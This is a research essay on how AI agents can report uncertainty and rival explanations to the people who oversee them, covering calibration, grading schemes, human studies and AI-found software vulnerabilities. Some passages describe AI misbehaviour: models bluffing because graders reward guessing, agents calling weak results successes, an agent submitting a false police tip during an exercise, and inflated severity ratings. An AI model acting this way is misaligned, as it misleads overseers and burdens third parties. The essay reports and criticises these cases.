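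It seems best for the agent to estimate the probabilities and for ordinary software, or the overseer, to apply the costs. You et al. tested this arrangement with eight models, and it scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. Most of the benefit came from doing the arithmetic properly. A rule that used each model's average accuracy did at least as well as one that used its confidence in the particular question, which is a reason for caution about relying on that confidence.

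Sometimes nobody has told the agent what the costs are. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) studied this with small models in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. In one case, a model estimates the chance that a student will drop out and decides whether to offer support. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the chance is above 100/1,100, or 9%. The overseer's threshold of 1/6 for locking the accounts came from the same calculation. The researchers then replaced one of the costs with an irrelevant sentence, such as how many minutes the support would take. With training, the models learned to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. This training also made them worse at cases with nothing missing, so the researchers passed those cases to a second model. The pair did best for five of the six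 models they tested.

An agent could do the same with the payment records. It probably doesn't know how much locking everyone out for a day would cost the company, and it should say so.

### Building a prediction set

Split conformal prediction, the usual way to build a prediction set, uses past cases to determine how long the list of candidate answers has to be.

Suppose the company wants lists of possible causes that include the true cause at least 80% of the time. It has records of nine past incidents whose causes it eventually established, and the agent has not seen the outcomes.

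1. For each past incident, the agent gives a probability to every cause it can think of. The company writes down the probability that the agent gave to the true one. From highest to lowest, the nine figures are 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 55%, 40%, 30% and 10%.
2. The company adds one to the number of incidents and multiplies by the chosen rate, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8. It would round up if the result were not a whole number.
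3. The eighth-highest figure, 30%, becomes the cut-off.
4. For a new incident, the agent lists every cause to which it gives at least 30%.

If the agent assigns a probability of 55% to the script, 40% to a thief and 5% to an employee's mistake, the list is "the script or a thief". If it assigns 80% to the script and 15% to a thief, the list contains only the script.

The method works because, if the new incident is of the same kind as the other nine, the probability the agent gives to its true cause is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked. It therefore has an eight in ten chance of being among the top eight, which puts it at or above the cut-off. The agent's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, but if they are poor, the cut-off falls and the lists get longer.

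The 80% guarantee applies to the method over many incidents, and the figure is the same for easy and baffling cases. It doesn't mean that the list the agent wrote about this particular Monday, "the script or a thief", has an 80% chance of being right.

An overall guarantee also doesn't ensure accuracy for any particular kind of incident. Suppose that out of 100 incidents, 90 are script faults and 10 are thefts. A system that always lists the script and never lists a thief would be right 90% of the time, so it would satisfy an 80% guarantee while missing every theft.

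Causes that the agent didn't think of count as 0% in the first step. If two of the nine past incidents had such causes, the eighth-highest figure would be 0%, and the list would have to include everything, even causes that nobody has imagined. This result is at least accurate, since no cut-off can make up for a bad set of candidates.

Finally, new incidents have to resemble the old ones. Thieves change their methods, sometimes because the old ones stopped working. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, show how easily a related kind of guarantee can fail. They studied models that give a probability to each of several options and act alone only when the highest probability reaches a threshold. For one commercial model, they chose the threshold on English text so that 95% of the decisions it made alone would be right. The guarantee held in only 8 of 51 other language settings.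 A guarantee based on clean text also failed when the text contained ordinary typing mistakes.

How the threshold was chosen also mattered. When it was set where past accuracy reached the target, the promise failed in 147 of 190 evaluations, even though the new data were of the same kind as the old. The promise held in all 190 when the threshold was set by a stricter statistical test, which allows for luck in the past cases. Luck would strongly affect a threshold based on only nine past incidents, so the company should treat its threshold as provisional.

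### Saying less to be right more often

An agent can also hedge by being less specific. Someone who isn't sure whether a meeting took place on 3 or 4 May can safely say "early May".

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) turned this into a procedure in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*. They asked a small model, Llama 3 8B, each question 100 times and grouped the answers by meaning. Starting from the most common answer, they added the other groups in batches, closest in meaning first. After each addition, they had a stronger model write one vaguer claim that covered all the answers included so far. They then used questions with known answers to work out how vague the claims had to be to reach a chosen level of accuracy. On new questions, accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range. The small model's vaguer answers were also right more often than the precise answers of GPT-4o, a much stronger model.

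Accuracy gained by making a claim more general can be worthless. The researchers adjusted their grading so that it did not penalise general answers, then trained a model to do the rewriting. Given the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994, the model wrote "in the year 1994" when the required confidence was moderate, and "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate" when it was higher. The statement that "a script error and/or unauthorised access may have occurred" is similarly uninformative about the payment records.

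The procedure works well when the possible answers are similar. If the agent's runs disagree about which line of the migration script was at fault, "a fault in the script" covers them all, and the programmer who repairs it still knows where to look. But the most precise claim that covers both the script and the thief is something like "a command from the script's account deleted the records", which the overseer could already read in the deletion log. An agent should therefore be vague about details that don't affect how people respond to the problem, and state the alternatives separately when the difference would change the response.

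### What graders reward

Developers train and compare models by scoring their answers, so a model's habits partly reflect the scoring. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models bluff for the same reason students do in exams. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing can raise the score but not lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still rate it below a fair answer that contained made-up facts.

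They propose stating a confidence target in the question. The instruction might be to answer only if more than 90% sure, since a mistake loses nine points and "I don't know" scores zero. For a target of t, the penalty is t/(1 − t). An agent that is 55% sure of the script would average 0.55 − (0.45 × 9) = −3.5 points by naming it, so it does better to decline. The experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that stating a penalty won't change much by itself, but it would let developers train models to respond to one.

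Kalai and colleagues concede that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are not the only possible verdicts. An agent that is 95% sure the culprit is either the script or a thief has something better to report than "I don't know". Benchmarks disagree about what that is worth:

- The grading instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* accept an answer that "matches, implies or covers" the true one. Taken literally, "the script or a thief" is correct if either of them did it.
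- *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) has a separate rule for hedged replies with several candidate answers, under which some of them count as not attempted.
- The instructions in *SealQA* (2025) allow hedging only if the reply contains the whole true answer and nothing incorrect. Since at least one of two rival explanations must be false, a strict grader would mark the reply wrong.

The same sentence could therefore count as right, missing or wrong. Graders also make mistakes when applying their own rules. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) compares three automatic graders with carefully checked labels on 240 replies. Two language models agreed with the labels 97% and 95% of the time, and a simpler program that matched wording agreed 84%. A company that scores its agents' reports with such a program could easily penalize careful phrasing by accident.

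A strict grader brings back guessing, because the agent does better by naming only the script, even when it is unsure. A lenient grader encourages the agent to list every possibility. An agent that gives the script 55%, a thief 40% and an employee's mistake 5% can expect to be marked right 55% of the time if it names only the most likely cause, 95% of the time if it names the top two, and every time if it names all three.

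Other scoring schemes avoid both faults. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) includes one that lets a model keep trying until it finds the right option. With four options, the model earns 1 point for succeeding on the first attempt, 2/3 on the second, 1/3 on the third and 0 on the fourth. This rewards a well-ordered list and resembles the overseer's situation, since each wrong suggestion wastes a check. In another scheme, the model divides its confidence among the options, for example 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%.

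One standard way to mark such a division is the Brier score. For each option, the grader takes the difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 for the true option and 0 for the others, then squares the differences and adds them up. Lower is better. If 55%, 40% and 5% really are the chances of the three causes, the agent can expect the following scores:

| What the agent reports | Expected Brier score |
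|---|---|
| 55% script, 40% thief, 5% employee's mistake | 0.54 |
| A third for each | 0.67 |
| 100% script | 0.90 |

The honest report scores best, the padded list scores worse and the bluff scores worst. The scoring is also consistent with the no-admission rule. If the script was to blame, the agent loses a little for giving the thief a 40% probability, but far less than if it had asserted that there was a thief.

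Training on such a score can work. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to give one answer and its confidence in that answer. The model earned a point for being right and lost the square of the gap between its confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is right 55% of the time would average 0.30 points by reporting 55% confidence and only 0.10 by reporting certainty. The point for being right is essential because some earlier methods rewarded calibration alone, so a model could earn full marks by giving an answer that was sure to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence in it.

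The questions required facts from several paragraphs, some of which were removed so that the model would often lack what it needed. Training with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 37 points. The new reward gave 62.1% accuracy and an error of 3 points. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the error rose from 40 points to 46 with ordinary training and fell to 21 with the new reward. An error of 21 points is still large, and an agent investigating a new kind of failure is closer to the unfamiliar case.

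Damani and colleagues also ran a check that is well suited to rival explanations. If only one answer can be right, a model's confidence in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. They asked each question several times and added up the model's confidence in the different answers. For the newly trained model, the totals were close to 100% on familiar questions but higher on unfamiliar ones. An overseer could run the same check on an agent. If the agent gives the script 70% in one run and a thief 60% in another, the total is 130%, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

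Much of the same team has since trained models to give several answers in one response. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* that this suits questions with more than one valid answer or with uncertainty that more thought cannot remove. Their models used fewer words than competing methods to produce a set of answers and were substantially more accurate on programming tasks. The models are meant to give a confidence for each answer, which is close to what an overseer needs from a list of causes.

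All of these methods depend on somebody finding out the truth. If the overseer restores the payment records and nobody establishes what deleted them, there is nothing to score the listed possibilities against. The incidents that get solved may also be the easier ones, in which case training on them would make an agent too confident about the rest.

Research reports are even harder to score, because there may be no known answer and the reader relies on the agent's own account of its experiments. Suppose a company asks an agent to invent a better way to train language models, and the agent's best method achieves only a small fraction of the gain from a method that people designed. If the agent's report calls this a success, a reader who hasn't seen the measurements can't tell that the claim is wrong.

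An agent could make the same mistake even if its list of causes is short and its percentages look sensible. Suppose it runs the migration script on a copy of the old database, and three of the 450 missing records vanish. The agent should report that number, because if it says the test "reproduced the deletion", the overseer will greatly overestimate the chance that the script is faulty.

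## What people do with several possible answers

Even if the agent's list of causes is honest and its percentages have some basis, the overseer still has to read "the script or a thief" and decide what to do. Researchers have tested how people respond when an AI gives them several answers, a hedged answer, or a single confident one, and some of the results suggest that a careful report may not be enough.

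Most participants were members of the public who were paid a few pounds or dollars to answer questions online, and the researchers already knew the answers. An overseer usually has more expertise, more time and more to lose, which might make them better at handling alternatives, but it would be unwise to assume so.

### Choosing from a list

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a list of possible answers helps people who must choose one. Each of 450 participants did one of three tasks: naming an everyday object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, picking the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. A third of the participants had no help, a third saw the three answers a model ranked as most likely, and the rest saw a prediction set, a list that was shorter when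 the model was more confident. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and participants knew how often.

People with prediction sets were more accurate than people with fixed lists of three on every task, and more accurate than people with no help. They were not consistently faster. The sets were shorter than the lists, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers. Many contained only one answer, and people were most accurate on those. When the researchers lengthened the sets for the emotion task from an average of 2.5 answers to 2.8, accuracy fell from 59% to 57%. That drop could be chance, but it is consistent with the 55% people scored with fixed lists.

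So a good part of the benefit came from cases in which the model had effectively made the decision. But an agent that writes "the script or a thief" lists alternatives only when it can't decide. The emotion task shows how hard it can be to choose from such a list. The sets contained the right answer 92% of the time, and participants chose something from the set 92% of the time, but they were right only 59% of the time. They would have done better by always accepting the model's top-ranked answer, which was right 67% of the time, but the researchers had deliberately hidden the ranking. An agent has no such reason to hide which explanation it rates as more likely.

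Longer lists can make people less accurate. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), 600 people each labelled 16 photographs with either no help, the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a prediction set. Twelve of the photographs had heavy blur, frost or snow added, so they looked unlike the ones the researchers had used to set up the lists. On the ordinary photographs, people with prediction sets were less accurate than people who saw the model's top answers, but on the distorted ones they were more accurate, especially when the sets were small.

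This makes sense because the other answers are worth having when the model's first answer is probably wrong. Otherwise they are a distraction. To keep its guarantee, the method also needed more than 100 labels for about 5% of the ordinary photographs. A new kind of failure in a payment system is more like a distorted photograph than an ordinary one, so an agent has reason to list alternatives there.

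Asking readers which format they like won't show which one helps them most. Zhang's participants would have paid roughly the same for each kind of help, although some kinds were more useful than others. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022), people rated prediction sets more useful than single answers and trusted the model more, but their accuracy was no better. That experiment had only 15 people in each group, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

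*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that there is no single correct way to use a prediction set. A set alone doesn't show how likely each answer is, so two overseers could reasonably respond to the same set in different ways. One might treat the script and the thief as equally likely, while the other plans for the thief because a thief would be worse.

### Adding to a list

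Doctors routinely write a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and use it to decide what to test for. They don't have to choose one condition immediately, so their position is closer to the overseer's.

*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 clinicians on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, the clinicians listed possible diagnoses unaided, then revised the list using either search tools or a language model built for diagnosis. The true diagnosis was among the first ten on 36% of the unaided lists, 44% of those made with search and 52% of those made with the model. The lists made with the model were also more comprehensive.

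Here the model's suggestions helped clinicians think of possibilities they had missed. But the model's own lists contained the true diagnosis 59% of the time, so the clinicians apparently left out some correct suggestions. A list of ten conditions is also a lenient standard, because a doctor who ranks the right disease eighth may still order the wrong test first. The cases came from published reports, not from patients waiting for treatment.

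### Accounts that contradict each other

Readers have more work to do with a report that gives two full accounts than with a list of labels. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany, each with supporting details. Participants answered the question before and after reading, and couldn't look anything up.

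Almost everyone believed the passages when they agreed or when there was only one. Of the 19 people who began with the right answer and read only passages naming Germany, 18 switched to Germany. Of the 16 who began with the right answer and read two passages for Germany and one for the United Kingdom, 11 switched. The groups were small, but the contradiction seems to have stopped a few people from abandoning a correct belief.

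Contradictions between passages apparently made people more likely to keep whatever view they already held, even a wrong one. Of the 38 people who began with a wrong answer and read only correct passages, 36 switched to the right one. When one of three passages was wrong, only 27 of 38 switched. An overseer who suspected a thief before opening the report might therefore still suspect one after reading two balanced accounts.

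Contradictory passages also improved people's scores on questions about the text, though the improvement appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how many passages were correct. It was clear with two passages and absent with three. People also did worse on the main question if a wrong passage came first. An agent that always lists the script first may therefore be steering its overseer unintentionally, and should say whether the order reflects its opinion.

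Participants in Lee's experiment thought less of an AI that contradicted itself. "How do you know which one is accurate?" one asked. That is a fair objection, because the AI stated each answer as fact, much as the Holmans asserted both incidents in their complaint against the foreman. An agent that introduces its accounts with "either" and explains why it can't choose might keep more of its reader's respect, but the experiment did not test this. If readers still think less of such an agent, a company comparing two agents may prefer the one that conceals its uncertainty.

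Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, varied the number of AI advisers. In their main experiment, 260 people each made 50 yes-or-no predictions about strangers. Depending on the group, they predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, would commit another crime within two years or would want a second date. They made a first guess, read advice with reasons from one, three or five advisers, then gave a final answer. Each adviser was right 70% of the time.

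Having three advisers instead of one raised accuracy from 71% to 74% for predicting income and from 64% to 68% for predicting second dates, but made no significant difference for predicting crime. Having five instead of one did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the tasks.

Disagreement among the advisers had an effect similar to the one in Lee's experiment. In the income task, people who were right when most of the three advisers were wrong kept their answer only 21% of the time if the advisers were unanimous, but 60% of the time if one adviser agreed with them. Disagreement also made people less likely to correct their mistakes. People who were wrong when most of the advisers were right accepted the correction 90% of the time if the advisers were unanimous and 46% if they weren't.

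When five advisers split three to two, people's accuracy did not improve after reading the advice, and in the income and crime tasks they became less confident. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from too much conflicting information. A simpler explanation may be that a three-to-two vote on a yes-or-no question contains very little information. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the splits arose naturally and probably occurred in harder cases. Either way, an agent's report that it blamed the script in three runs and a thief in two would be of little use. The overseer needs to know why the runs reached different conclusions.

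Readers may not look at the second account. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people interpreted poems with help from an AI. One group saw one AI interpretation, with two more behind buttons, and many never opened them. Those who did wrote better interpretations but enjoyed the task less and felt less capable. Those who didn't open them did worse than people who had been given only one interpretation. People chose for themselves whether to click, so the keener readers may already have been better at the task. Even so, an agent that puts the stolen credential behind a link marked "other possibilities" gives readers little notice of it.

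### Hedged wording

A hedge gives the reader no extra options, so experiments that add a hedge to a single answer can isolate the effect of its wording. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. For two of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so both right and wrong answers had them.

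| What the group saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% |
| AI answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| Half of the AI answers hedged in the first person | 75% | 73% |
| Half of the AI answers hedged impersonally | 78% | 68% |

Only the first-person hedges significantly improved accuracy, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment is weak evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "it's not clear". The hedges also only brought people back to about the accuracy they would have reached without a mediocre AI. Within the first-person group, people did about as well on answers without a hedge as on answers with one. Seeing some hedges may have made them warier of the system as a whole, and they were less willing to use it again.

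Readers react strongly to the exact phrase. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different openings: 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, since all the listed figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase, but the gap between 4% and 96% is too large for that. If an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that a credential was stolen and writes "I'm not sure, maybe it's a stolen credential", it could lead its overseer to ignore a real theft.

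Microsoft's guide for designers, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, recommends testing hedges with a system's actual users, because attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire. A related Microsoft guide suggests hedged language when stakes are low or precise measurements are unavailable. It warns that a hedge can be too subtle to notice or too ambiguous to mean anything.

A radiologist who sees a faint shadow on a chest X-ray might write "cannot exclude pneumonia". The doctor who ordered the X-ray could take this as a real suspicion or as a remark that would be true of many X-rays. The radiologist could instead write "Either pneumonia or a partly collapsed lung; a fever and a raised white cell count would favour pneumonia". This is no more certain, but it gives the doctor two possibilities and something to check. The agent's "may have occurred" and its longer report on the payment records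 differ in the same way.

These experiments don't show how much of that improvement would come from the wording and how much from the second option. Kim and colleagues hedged single answers, and Cresswell and colleagues listed options without hedging them. A better test would use four versions of the same incident report. Two would name only the script, one with a hedge and one without. The other two would name both the script and the thief, also with and without a hedge. If the two reports naming both causes led readers to check for a thief equally often, the hedge would be adding nothing to the effect of naming the thief.

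### Evidence instead of a recommendation

An agent could also give probabilities for every option, or the reasons behind them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared these kinds of help on two tasks. The AI's answer was right on six out of ten questions in both tasks.

The researchers first asked 100 people to solve visual puzzles by working out the missing picture in a pattern. People without help got 25% right. The groups shown the AI's answer got between 54% and 61% right, whatever other information came with it. The group shown probabilities for all the options scored highest, but with only 20 people in each group, the differences between the kinds of help were not significant.

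Another 80 people answered questions from a law school admission test with different forms of help from an AI. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 49% right, and those who also saw probabilities for every option got 47%. Adding an explanation written by a language model raised the score to 73%, and only this group scored higher than the AI, which got 60%. This group also corrected 48% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 28% for people who saw only the answer.

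The contrast probably arises because readers can check a written explanation when the problem is itself a written argument. In the visual puzzles, people with written explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's mistakes. In a smaller experiment with 27 people, explanations of visual puzzles made participants more confident but no more accurate. An agent's reasons are also more useful if the overseer can check them. For example, "The deletion came from the script's account at 02:14", with a link to the log entry, is more useful than a fluent paragraph about why scripts fail.

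Cohen and colleagues also calculated how a simple rule would have scored for the people who saw probabilities for the visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the next one and otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have scored 70%, while the same people scored 61% by deciding for themselves. The researchers calculated this afterwards, so it needs a fresh test, but it suggests that the probabilities were useful and that readers did not use them fully.

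The computer scientist Tim Miller thinks AI should stop recommending answers in many cases. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes "evaluative AI", which helps people examine hypotheses by giving them evidence for and against each one. He accepts that recommendations may still be best for making decisions on a large scale.

One way to build such a system uses the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly an observation favours a hypothesis. It is the logarithm of a ratio:

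weight = log (probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the observation if it is false)

The deletion log fits the script and the thief equally well, so its ratio is 1 and its weight is 0. Now suppose the sign-in records show that someone used the account from abroad an hour earlier, which would happen 40% of the time with a thief but only 2% with a faulty script. The ratio is 20, so the weight is positive for the thief and equally negative for the script. An overseer who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the chance of a thief at 20/21, or about 95%.

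In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a system of this kind, which showed people evidence for and against each hypothesis without making a recommendation. These people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation, or an explanation without one. But they were slightly more likely than people who received a recommendation to reject the AI when it was right.

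That looks like a good trade for an investigation in which a wrong answer leaves a thief inside the system, though it also takes more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, notes that decision makers may prefer the ease of a recommendation, and argues that the extra work is worthwhile when the stakes are at least moderate and there is time to explore the options. An overseer with forty alerts to clear in a morning does not have that time, which is another reason to save the full comparison for incidents where the explanations call for different responses.

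Intelligence analysts have long used a pen-and-paper version of the same idea, called the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the hypotheses along the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. The analyst looks for the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, and for evidence, such as the deletion log, that fits every hypothesis. Long use doesn't prove that the method works, and filling in the table still takes judgement. An analyst who is already sure there was a thief can find a way to mark most of the evidence as fitting that hypothesis.

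### From answers to actions

Extra options and evidence seem to have helped most when readers could contribute something the AI lacked. People with prediction sets beat the model at recognising objects in photographs, and readers of the law school questions could follow an argument and spot its flaw. But people sorting Reddit comments by emotion had little to add, and did worse than the model alone. The overseer of the payment records, who can ask for an access log that the agent can't open, is therefore well placed to benefit.

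Nearly all of these experiments scored the reader's final answer, but an overseer may never give one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. This distinction is useful because an overseer can doubt a report without checking it, or check it and then follow it anyway. Kim and colleagues recorded some checking. Participants who saw first-person hedges said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. This was one of the more encouraging results for hedging, although the searches were self-reported and concerned medical facts.

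*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) comes closer to measuring what an overseer does. Participants fought a simulated forest fire by choosing where to use water at each step, and the researchers scored them on how much forest they saved. People did better when an AI narrowed their choices. But the AI narrowed a list of actions and did not report possible causes of the fire. A short list of places to put water is easier to act on than a short list of causes, since each item is already something to do.

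None of these experiments followed someone responsible for a working system from an AI's uncertain report to the repair. A simulation would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give security teams the case of the missing payment records with one of three reports: that the script caused the loss, that "a script error and/or unauthorised access may have occurred", or the two separate accounts with a test. They could record whether each team read the access log before restoring anything, how many hours it lost, and whether the stolen credential still worked at the end of the day.

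## Whether a list of possibilities shifts the burden of judgement

A security team that received the two separate accounts would still have to open the access log, interpret it and choose a response. Its members might reasonably ask what they needed the agent for. Their objection comes down to an argument in four steps:

1. A report with several options leaves the overseer to choose between them.
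2. The overseer has less time than the agent, or knows less about the incident.
3. The overseer therefore makes a worse choice than the agent would have made, or spends more on making it.
4. Nobody can fault the agent, because whichever option proves true was on its list.

The complaint that a list of possibilities shifts the burden of judgement is fair when the agent could have narrowed the list and didn't, but it is less convincing when the agent has already done everything it can to narrow it.

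### Finding out and deciding

A report with only one explanation still leaves the overseer to decide whether to believe it. An overseer who reads that the script deleted the payment records can restore them at once or have someone look for an intruder first, but a single confident answer gives the overseer no reason to look.

Choosing between possibilities also involves both finding out what happened and deciding what to do about it. McCormick's widow left the jury to decide between her accounts of the crash, but she still had to call the witnesses. An agent should likewise investigate as far as it can. If it had permission to run the migration script on a copy of the old database, but instead wrote "the script or a thief" after ten minutes, it has left the overseer to do work it should have done itself.

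People may rightly keep the decision even when the agent has no doubt about the facts. An agent that is 99% sure there is a thief should still probably ask before locking everyone out of their accounts, because the lockout would stop the company's work for a day, and the staff can demand an explanation from a manager in a way they can't from an agent. But the agent should not use the overseer's authority as an excuse to leave the facts unsettled.

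The access log falls between these cases. Somebody else has to open it because the company's own rules prevent the agent from doing so. The rules may have a good reason, such as protecting the staff's privacy. But if reports keep ending with "the access log will show which", the company should consider letting the agent read the log.

In July 2026 an AI agent made the opposite mistake by acting when it should have stopped. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) recounts that Claude used the site's form to submit a false tip, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. The site's records listed the tip as spam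 and nobody forwarded it to the police, who first heard of it when Anthropic told them almost twelve weeks later.

Hedging the tip with "might have information" did not make it acceptable. The agent was doing a made-up exercise and had no evidence about a murder, so it had nothing to report and was not in genuine doubt between two accounts. A lawyer would have had to make a reasonable inquiry before filing a complaint. The police ask much less of people who send tips, because someone who half remembers a face may be right, but this makes a tip line easy to misuse.

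Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems right, but in this case the low impact depended on the tip ending up as spam. If it had reached a detective, somebody would have had to spend time on it and perhaps tell a grieving family about a new lead.

### What the overseer knows

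Overseers usually have less time than the agent, but they do not always know less. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free data-transfer program with many billions of installations. In his slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he wrote that AI is "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context". A bug is a vulnerability only if an attacker could gain something from it, and that depends on how people use the program. The program's maintainers are likely to know how it is used better than a model that has only read the code.

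The experiments with prediction sets suggest that it can be sensible to leave the choice to a reader who knows something relevant. But the reader also needs time to apply that knowledge.

### Forty-five reports in one email

AI produces reports of software vulnerabilities faster than people can judge them. The comparison with a list of rival explanations is imperfect, because forty-five claims about curl could all be true. But somebody still has to judge whether each claim is real and how much it matters.

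Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described how curl handled such reports a year earlier. The project received three or four a week, and a team of seven experienced maintainers assessed them. Each assessment took from hours to several days and usually involved several people.

Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that on 5 November 2026 the project received a single automated email from Anthropic disclosing 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Assessing the 45 claimed vulnerabilities at only four hours each would take one person four and a half working weeks. Stenberg did not complain of being ambushed, because curl had signed up for OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service. He also thought that other people with AI tools would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately.

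VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the early results. Of 34 reports that curl had published, the maintainers had assessed 25. They found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

There is a similar backlog across open-source software, meaning software whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations its strongest models for finding vulnerabilities. It also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. VulnCheck, a security company, analysed the ledger as it stood on 2 November, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported its counts:

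| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

On these figures, maintainers had fixed about one in 23 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. VulnCheck also calculated that Anthropic's total findings had grown by 11,813 since early September, while the number fixed had grown by 15.

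Cornelißen (2026), in the German article *Glasswing*, compared these counts with Anthropic's own dashboard and found VulnCheck's reading too harsh. Anthropic counts 629 flaws patched after a report, whether or not the maintainer replied, which is about one in eight of the 5,087 reported. Cornelißen also pointed out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its analysis by advertising its own product. Some of the reports were recent, so maintainers had had little time to act on them. But even by Anthropic's count, most of the flaws were still unpatched.

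### Too vague, or too many?

Better writing would help if the reports were vague, and vagueness and falsehood were once a large part of the problem. One AI-written report examined in Stenberg's slides named a function that did not exist and described a crash that never happened. In February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports. The rewards had given people a reason to send in anything that might count.

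By October AI reports had improved. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, called them "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". Each of Anthropic's 45 findings came with its own report, code that reproduced the problem and, in many cases, a suggested patch, which made them far more specific than "a script error and/or unauthorised access may have occurred".

The maintainers were still overwhelmed. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, described an "avalanche" that had left all the key maintainers "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink". The reports had become both more numerous and better, so this case cannot separate the effects of the two changes. But the maintainers found the reports accurate, so vagueness cannot be the reason they struggled with them.

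Better reports may even take longer to deal with, as Stenberg says in his slides. A maintainer can close a report about a nonexistent function as soon as someone notices the error, but a real crash needs somebody to work out whether an attacker could exploit it. This is a problem for the pleading model, which asks for clear accounts with evidence for each, because an agent that followed it perfectly could still give its overseer more than they can review.

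The reports seem to have been least reliable about how much each flaw mattered. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If nearly every finding is rated urgent, the maintainer has to work out alone which to handle first. But severity ratings were not always inflated. In the email to curl, Anthropic rated one flaw as medium and the other 44 as low.

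A high accuracy rate can hide this problem. Anthropic's dashboard showed a true-positive rate of 94.2% for the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, about 17% of the total. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), that rate includes duplicates and findings that maintainers will not fix, so a finding can count as correct even though it gives the maintainer nothing new to do. A company that scored its agent only on whether each listed possibility was real would also miss whether the list gave its reader anything new to act on.

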